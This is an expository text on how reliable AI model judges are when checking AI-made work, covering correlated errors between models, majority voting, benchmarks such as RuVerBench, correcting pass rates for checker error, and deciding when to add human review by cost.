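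Majority voting still helped. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, one very bad program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures, and two better ones can easily outvote it. The share with no failures improved less, from 56% of single programs to 68% of groups. In their introduction, Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but their own analysis of the faults points mainly to mistakes in the programs, so a clearer specification would probably not have prevented most of them.

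### How much a second model helps

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. Let *e*₁ and *e*₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated. Then:

shared false accepts = *e*₁*e*₂ + *ρ* × √(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)) × √(*e*₂(1 − *e*₂))

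Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%. If their errors are unrelated, both accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, this happens 2.9% of the time, nearly six times as often.

The formula also shows why choosing a checker from another company may not help: if the new checker is less accurate, that can cancel the benefit of its greater independence. In tests of 15 open-weight models, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared false accepts fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' verdicts, shared false accepts rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. In the example above, replacing the 5% model with one that accepts 8% of false claims leaves shared false accepts at 2.9%, even if the correlation is only 0.26.

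These family comparisons used readings of the models' internal activity, not their written answers. The models also judged fixed claims, and Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's writing. More accurate models may not solve the problem either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they agreed with each other more often when both were wrong.

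Adding more judges soon stops helping. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

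effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × average correlation)

For nine judges, this gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, and an unlimited number of similar judges would give only about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. People often disagreed about these sentences too, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings.

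The pattern is similar for questions with an official answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

A majority vote discards a right answer that only one checker gives, but a critic that can prove its point doesn't need a majority. In the coding study by Zhang and colleagues, an objection from any critic sent the work back to the agent. Four critics, all copies of the same model, raised the share of Terminal-Bench tasks solved from 62.7% to 65.8%, at 1.33 times the total cost of using one. The critics' errors were presumably correlated, but each could try different tests, and one failing example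 was enough to show the agent what was wrong. The same rule would work badly for matters of opinion, because four critics without a clear standard would have four chances to raise a needless objection.

Testing models for contradictions can also reveal some shared errors when the right answers are unknown. Gorbett and colleagues gave pairs of models a claim and, separately, its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. With a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this test exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in written answers. It can't expose the rest, because two models that both accept the false claim and reject the true one look just like two models that are right.

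Someone choosing a second model to check a price overview should therefore care more about the model's accuracy on similar work than about which company made it. The checker should open the competitors' pages itself and have no way to edit the overview. But if the request doesn't say which competitors to cover, the maker and the checker may both overlook the same one, and switching to another model may not fix that.

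## Measuring how far to trust the verdicts

To learn how often a checker is wrong, a company has to compare its verdicts with gold labels, which are trusted answers, usually from people. Running the checker again shows only how consistent it is, and a checker without criteria can be consistently wrong.

### Testing a checker before relying on it

1. Draw a random sample of the kind of work the checker will receive.
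2. Have two people label each piece separately, one criterion at a time, without seeing the checker's verdicts. Where they disagree, they go back to the evidence and settle the label.
3. Run the checker on the same pieces. For each criterion, calculate the false-accept rate (the share of unmet cases it passed) and the false-reject rate (the share of met cases it failed).
4. Put an interval around each rate.
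5. Plant known defects in good work and count how many the checker catches.
6. Repeat the test after any change of model, prompt or criteria.

Separate error rates for each criterion show what to fix. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against checklists of ten facts. Zhu built the answers from known facts, so the right label for each fact was certain. The judge was wrong in 4.72% of its verdicts, almost always because it passed a fact that was missing. It passed 10.4% of the missing facts and failed 0.1% of the facts that were present. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so rewriting those five might help more than switching models.

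The false-accept rate is estimated only from work that fails the criterion, so its confidence interval is often wider than people expect. If 10% of the work fails, a sample of 500 pieces contains about 50 failures. If the checker passes five of those, its estimated false-accept rate is 10%, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 21%.

Related cases widen the interval further. Zhu's 1,800 verdicts covered answers to only 13 questions, and three questions produced more than half of the errors. Treating the verdicts as independent would give an interval of about 3.7% to 5.7% for the overall error rate. Zhu resampled whole questions instead and got 2.6% to 6.9%. A company with twenty reports about the same customer has a similar problem.

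An error rate should also account for missing verdicts. Zhu's software couldn't read the judge's output for 30 of the 210 answers, and the 4.72% error rate excludes them. Counting all 30 as errors would raise it to 18.3%.

When work that fails a criterion is rare, planted defects can supply examples. In the EvidenceNet study, it took altered dossiers to discover that both model judges passed everything. The defects need to be hard to spot. Judges made almost no errors on an easier version of Zhu's test, so Zhu replaced many of the missing facts with plausible sentences on the same subject. In an answer about refrigerators, the judge rejected a sentence that had the heat flowing the wrong way, but it passed a fact about an expansion valve that the answer never mentioned. Planted defects cover only the faults somebody thought of, so the random sample is still necessary.

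If a team adjusts the prompt until the checker does well on the labelled sample, the final score will overstate the checker's accuracy. The team needs to run the last test on cases it didn't use while adjusting the prompt.

### How well models apply written criteria

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) did this kind of labelling on a large scale in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* Their benchmark, RuVerBench, released in June 2026, contains 2,458 cases, each with a piece of AI-made work, one criterion and a human label. The work is a research report in 1,615 cases and the full record of a coding agent's run in the other 843. The coding records are about seven times as long as the reports on average.

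Two groups of people labelled every case separately and agreed on 90.4%, and the researchers settled the rest by going back to the evidence. The labelling took about 500 hours. The labelling rules would suit most teams. An agent's plan to do something doesn't count as having done it, and labellers can't add requirements that the criterion doesn't state.

The researchers scored 18 models on balanced accuracy:

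balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of met criteria the judge passes + share of unmet criteria it fails)

Balanced accuracy was calculated for each of four categories of criteria, and the results were averaged. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading because 698 of the 843 coding criteria were met. A judge that marked every criterion as met would be right 83% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing.

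| | Research reports | Coding runs |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | 94.7 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 89.4 (GPT-5.4) |
| People, average of both groups | 94.5 | 90.5 |
| Hired labellers | 95.4 | 94.8 |
| Researchers' own group | 93.6 | 86.2 |
| Weakest categories across models | Logic, facts | Tool use, rules |

The best models therefore did about as well as the average person in the study. The comparison slightly favours the people, because the final labels were based on their own labels. On coding runs, though, the hired labellers scored more than five points higher than the best model.

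Overall scores can hide a weak category. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 83.0 on coding runs but only 72.1 on criteria about tool use, which a model has to judge by following many commands and their results through a long record. Models also commonly passed work that met only part of a criterion, or failed work for lacking something the criterion didn't require. One criterion required the agent to write to the user in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro passed a run in English because the user's request was in English.

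The three leading models' errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding runs, though chance alone would produce even less overlap. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding runs and lenient on research reports, so a judge that is strict on one kind of work may be lenient on another.

Balanced accuracy also doesn't show how far to trust a pass. Suppose the best model in each domain passes unmet criteria and fails met ones at the same rate, 5.3% on research reports and 10.6% on coding runs. Only 39% of the research criteria were met, so about 92% of the passes would be right. On coding runs, where 83% were met, about 98% of the passes would be right even though the judge is less accurate there, but only about 64% of its fails would be.

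### Prompts, batches and votes

Peng and colleagues then tried several ways of running six of the models on a fifth of the cases. On coding runs, an instruction to be strict raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2, so a prompt that improves one judge can make another worse.

Asking about several criteria at once saves money because the judge reads the work only once. On research reports, the effect on scores ranged from a loss of 6.5 points to a gain of 2.3. On coding runs, every model did worse with four or five criteria per request, and GLM-5.1 lost 35.4 points with five. Losses this large are unlikely to be chance, although a few wrong verdicts could move a score by several points, because the test used one-fifth of the coding cases, which probably included only about 30 unmet criteria.

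Majority voting, in which the same judge answers several times, helped a little. Most of the gain came from the first three to five votes, and the largest was 4.5 points. If a judge gives the right answer with probability *p* each time, a majority of three is right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

If each vote is independent and has probability *p* of being correct, a majority of three is correct with probability of about 0.90 when *p* = 0.8, but only 0.35 when *p* = 0.4. Voting therefore makes a judge more reliable on criteria it usually gets right and less reliable on those it usually gets wrong. For GPT-OSS-120B on coding runs, about a fifth of the criteria were ones it usually got wrong. On those, it was right 10.5% of the time with one vote and never with nine, and its overall score was 3.6 points lower with nine votes.

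### The criteria that RuVerBench left out

Before scoring any model, the researchers removed about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify. One required the "most up-to-date" information without specifying a date or a source. The scores therefore show how well models apply clear criteria, and the models would probably do worse on an unedited list. A team testing its own checker should count the criteria its labellers can't settle and send them back to whoever wrote them. Dropping them without reporting them would make the checker look better than it will be in use.

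### Whether newer models do better

The RuVerBench scores date from spring 2026, and no one seems to have published scores for newer leading models. At the end of November, *BiArbiter* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the June scores and added scores only for small models. The paper's own model, with about four billion parameters, scored 65.77 on coding runs.

Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, tested newer judges on different work. They had investment bankers label 2,464 criteria for AI-made spreadsheets, presentations and reports from 24 tasks. The judge model ran inside Gandalf, a checker the researchers built, which opens the files and decides for itself how to examine them. They scored it with F1 on the unmet criteria:

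F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of a checker's fail verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of unmet criteria that it fails. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.895 in a single run, and the older GPT-5.4 scored 0.892. A newer model is not always a better checker. GPT-6.1-Sol is newer than GPT-5.4 but scored only 0.849, at less than half the cost.

Batching criteria did much less harm here than on RuVerBench's coding runs. Gandalf scored 0.858 with 64 criteria per session, 0.880 with 16 and 0.870 with four. Reducing the batch from 64 to four raised the cost from about $10 to $72. Gandalf can return to the files for each criterion, which may explain the difference from RuVerBench.

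With Gemini 3 Flash, Gandalf's error rate ranged from 4.8% when it compared a stated figure with its source to 16.1% when it checked visual presentation. The rate was 15.4% when it traced a value from one file or sheet to another. Dücker and colleagues also tested Archipelago, an existing checker that reads text extracted from the files. On the banking work, Archipelago was wrong in 10.3% of verdicts and Gandalf in 9.2%. On a set of personal-assistant tasks, such as sending messages and booking events, Archipelago's error rate rose to 21.8% and Gandalf's fell to 5.3%. Gandalf is the researchers' own system, and the second set of tasks isn't public, but the change in Archipelago's results is a good reason to test a checker on the work it will receive.

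### How errors add up

The bankers' rubrics had a median of 104 criteria. With errors in 9.2% of verdicts, a rubric of that length would contain nine or ten wrong ones. Even short rubrics are rarely free of errors. If a checker judges each of *k* criteria correctly with probability *c*, and its errors are independent, then:

chance that every verdict is right = *c*ᵏ

If a checker is 95% accurate on each of 12 criteria and its errors are independent, it will get all 12 right about 54% of the time (0.95¹²). To get all 12 right 95% of the time, it would need to be 99.6% accurate on each.

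Errors usually aren't independent. Zhu's judge tended to make several mistakes on the same answer, which left more answers judged without any mistakes. If all the errors fell on the same pieces of work, 95% of pieces would have every verdict right, so the real figure is usually between 54% and 95%.

A wrong verdict on one criterion doesn't always change the final decision. Suppose missing any of the 12 criteria is enough to reject a piece of work, 70% of pieces meet all 12, and the rest miss exactly one. The table compares two checkers under these conditions. The first wrongly fails 5% of the criteria that are met and wrongly passes 5% of those that are missed. The second has the error rates of Zhu's judge, which was also right about 95% of the time on Zhu's data.

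| | 5% false accepts, 5% false rejects | 10.4% false accepts, 0.1% false rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Good work passed | 54% | 99% |
| Bad work passed | 3% | 10% |
| Pass reliability | 98% | 96% |

The first checker's passes are slightly more reliable, but it rejects nearly half of the good work. It passes bad work only if it misses the one fault and makes no mistakes on the other 11 criteria. The first checker might be acceptable if the maker can easily revise rejected work, but the second is probably better if each rejection adds a day.

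### Correcting a pass rate

A lenient checker makes the maker look better than it is. Someone who knows the checker's error rates can correct for this, in the same way that epidemiologists correct the results of imperfect medical tests. As before, *p* is the share of work that is right, and *a* and *b* are the shares of right and wrong work that the checker passes. The observed pass rate, *o*, is then *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*, and solving for *p* gives:

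*p* = (*o* − *b*) ÷ (*a* − *b*)

In an invented example, a company tests its checker on 200 right pieces of work and 100 wrong ones. The checker passes 190 of the right pieces, so *a* is 0.95, and 25 of the wrong ones, so *b* is 0.25. It then passes 600 of 1,000 new pieces. The corrected share of new work that is right is (0.60 − 0.25) ÷ (0.95 − 0.25), or 50%. Pass reliability is 0.95 × 0.50 ÷ 0.60, or about 79%.

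The interval has to allow for uncertainty in all three measured rates. If *n* is the number of new pieces, *m*₁ the number of labelled right pieces and *m*₂ the number of labelled wrong ones, the approximate standard error is:

√[*o*(1 − *o*)/*n* + *p*²*a*(1 − *a*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *p*)²*b*(1 − *b*)/*m*₂] ÷ (*a* − *b*)

The standard error here is about 4 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from 42% to 58%. A manager who ignored the checker's errors would wrongly report 60%, with a narrower interval of 57% to 63%.

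Most of the uncertainty comes from having only 100 labelled wrong pieces. Labelling 300 more wrong pieces would narrow the interval from ±7.8 points to ±5.7, while running the checker on 3,000 more unlabelled pieces would narrow it only to ±6.8.

In Zhu's data, the judge passed 59.7% of the facts, and the formula corrects this to 55.1%, the true share. The match only confirms the arithmetic, since the error rates came from the same answers. On new answers, the uncertainty in the false-accept rate alone would put the corrected figure between about 52% and 57%.

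The correction works only if the checker makes errors on the new work as often as it did on the labelled work. A negative result is a sign that the error rates may have changed. If the company's checker passed only 20% of a new batch, the formula would give −7%, most likely because the new work differs from the labelled sample.

### What agreement figures can hide

Reports on model judges often give a single figure, the percentage of verdicts on which the judge agrees with people. Suppose 80 of 100 pieces of work are right. One judge passes all 80 but also passes ten of the 20 wrong pieces. Another fails all 20 wrong pieces but also fails ten of the right ones. Both agree with people 90% of the time, but the first passes half of the wrong pieces and the second passes none.

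Using an agreement figure also means assuming that every case has one right answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studied cases where a rater could reasonably give more than one. The usual method is to make each rater choose one answer, then pick the judge that best matches those choices. The researchers prefer to ask raters for every answer they consider reasonable. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, the usual method selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected with the fuller ratings.

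Suppose 100 people read a comment. Forty think it is clearly toxic, 30 think it clearly isn't, and 30 think either answer is reasonable. If those 30 have to choose, and half of them choose "toxic", 55% of all the answers will be "toxic". A judge's ratings over repeated runs might split the same way as the people's, but with "not toxic" as its answer whenever either would be reasonable. It would then call the comment toxic in only 40% of runs, and the usual method would count that as a disagreement. Another judge might rate the comment clearly toxic in 55% of runs and clearly harmless in the rest. It would match people's forced choices perfectly, even though it never rated both answers as reasonable, as 30 of the people did.

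This matters when someone uses the judge to make decisions. A website might want to remove any comment that at least 60% of readers could reasonably call toxic. Seventy of the 100 people could reasonably call this comment toxic, so the website should remove it. The first judge would remove the comment if it listed every reasonable answer, and the second would keep it. Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can tell from forced choices alone which answers people found reasonable, unless the instructions say what to choose when several apply.

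The experiments had no fuller ratings from people, so the researchers simulated them from people's forced choices, under a range of assumptions about how people decide when unsure. The 31% is what could happen under some of those assumptions. The judges were also older models. When the simulated people were rarely unsure, a measure that compares the whole spread of forced choices did almost as well as the fuller ratings.

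The paper's first recommendation is to remove the indeterminacy, for example by adding a "maybe" option and stating when to use it. If that isn't possible, raters should mark every reasonable answer. A team that already has forced-choice ratings can collect both kinds for a small subset, and about 100 cases worked nearly as well as a full set. A "both" label on an acceptance criterion also helps the requester, who can decide which reading to enforce and rewrite the criterion.

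### Reliability coefficients that describe the test

Some researchers measure judges with reliability coefficients from educational testing, which don't need gold labels. Zhu's paper, published in September 2026, explains why three of these can mislead. All three use data from one judge with one prompt, so they can't separate the judge's errors from the properties of the work and the checklist.

The best known of the three, KR-20, measures how far the items on a test rank people in the same order. For a judge's pass-or-fail verdicts on *K* criteria, it is:

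KR-20 = *K*/(*K* − 1) × (1 − sum of *q*ⱼ(1 − *q*ⱼ) ÷ variance of total scores)

where *q*ⱼ is the share of answers that pass criterion *j*. The other two need a pass mark. The dependability index compares how far scores lie from the pass mark with how much they vary by chance, and Livingston–Lewis accuracy estimates how often a pass or fail would match the result from a much longer checklist.

Zhu calculated each one twice, once from the judge's verdicts and once from the true labels, which contain no errors. The table uses a pass mark of five facts out of ten.

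| Measure | Judge's verdicts | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pass-or-fail decisions that match the true labels | 0.928 | 1 |
| KR-20 | 0.522 | 0.523 |
| Dependability index | 0.600 | 0.543 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.812 | 0.781 |

A perfect judge would have almost the same KR-20 as this one and would score lower on the other two measures. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on how much the answers varied in quality. A team could therefore raise its judge's KR-20 without making the judge more accurate, by adding some very good and very bad work to the test.

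The coefficients are sound as measures of a checklist. KR-20 can show whether its criteria rank work consistently, and Livingston–Lewis can help estimate whether work that passes would still pass under a different choice of criteria. A team needs gold labels to learn about the judge, or it can vary the wording of the prompt to see how much the verdicts change. Zhu also recommends publishing each coefficient next to the same coefficient calculated from the gold labels, which takes one extra line of code. The study used one judge and artificial answers, so its error rates may not apply elsewhere, but the objection to the coefficients doesn't depend on those rates.

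### Setting the bar by cost

No error rate is acceptable for every job. Whether to accept passed work automatically depends on what a false accept costs and what it would cost to have a person look first. Let *w* be the share of passed work that is wrong, *d* the share of those errors that a reviewer would catch, *C* the cost of one false accept and *h* the cost of one review. Reviewing every pass is worth it when:

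*w* × *d* × *C* > *h*

In the invented company, 21% of passes are wrong. If a review costs $5 and catches 90% of the errors, it pays for itself once a false accept costs more than about $27. The share of errors a review catches, *d*, shouldn't be set to 1, because reviewers miss things. For example, one of RuVerBench's two groups of human labellers scored only 86.2 on coding runs.

The 21% is uncertain. Repeating the calculation with the two ends of the earlier interval gives a rough range of 8.5% to 33%, which puts the break-even cost between about $17 and $65.

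| Cost of a false accept | What to do with passed work |
|---|---|
| Below $17 | Accept it automatically |
| $17 to $65 | Have people review a random sample |
| Above $65 | Have people review all of it |

Reviewing a random sample of passes measures *w* directly. A sample of 200 would estimate it to within about six percentage points, which may be enough to choose between accepting everything and reviewing everything. A sample can't prevent most individual errors, because most of the wrong work is outside it. If every pass is equally likely to be wrong and one is worth reviewing, they all are. Even a company that accepts all passes should keep reviewing a small sample, in case the maker or the checker changes. If 5% of passes are wrong, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong pass.

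The sample should also include some work the checker rejected, since reviewing only passes can't reveal false rejects. If the checker reports its confidence, the least confident verdicts can also go to a person or a stronger model. The model in *BiArbiter* can withhold any verdict whose confidence is below a set threshold. Using confidence in these ways helps only if more confident verdicts are more often correct, which can be checked on the labelled sample.

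Some errors, such as a flaw in a one-off aircraft part, have consequences too large or too uncertain for this calculation, so an authorised person has to decide instead.

The amount of evidence needed can also differ between criteria for the same piece of work. For the CSV export, the shop owner might accept a model's verdict that the help page lists the right orders, because a mistake there would lead to one email from a confused reader. The owner would want much stronger evidence that a logged-out visitor can't download customers' data, and could get it by logging out and trying for two minutes.
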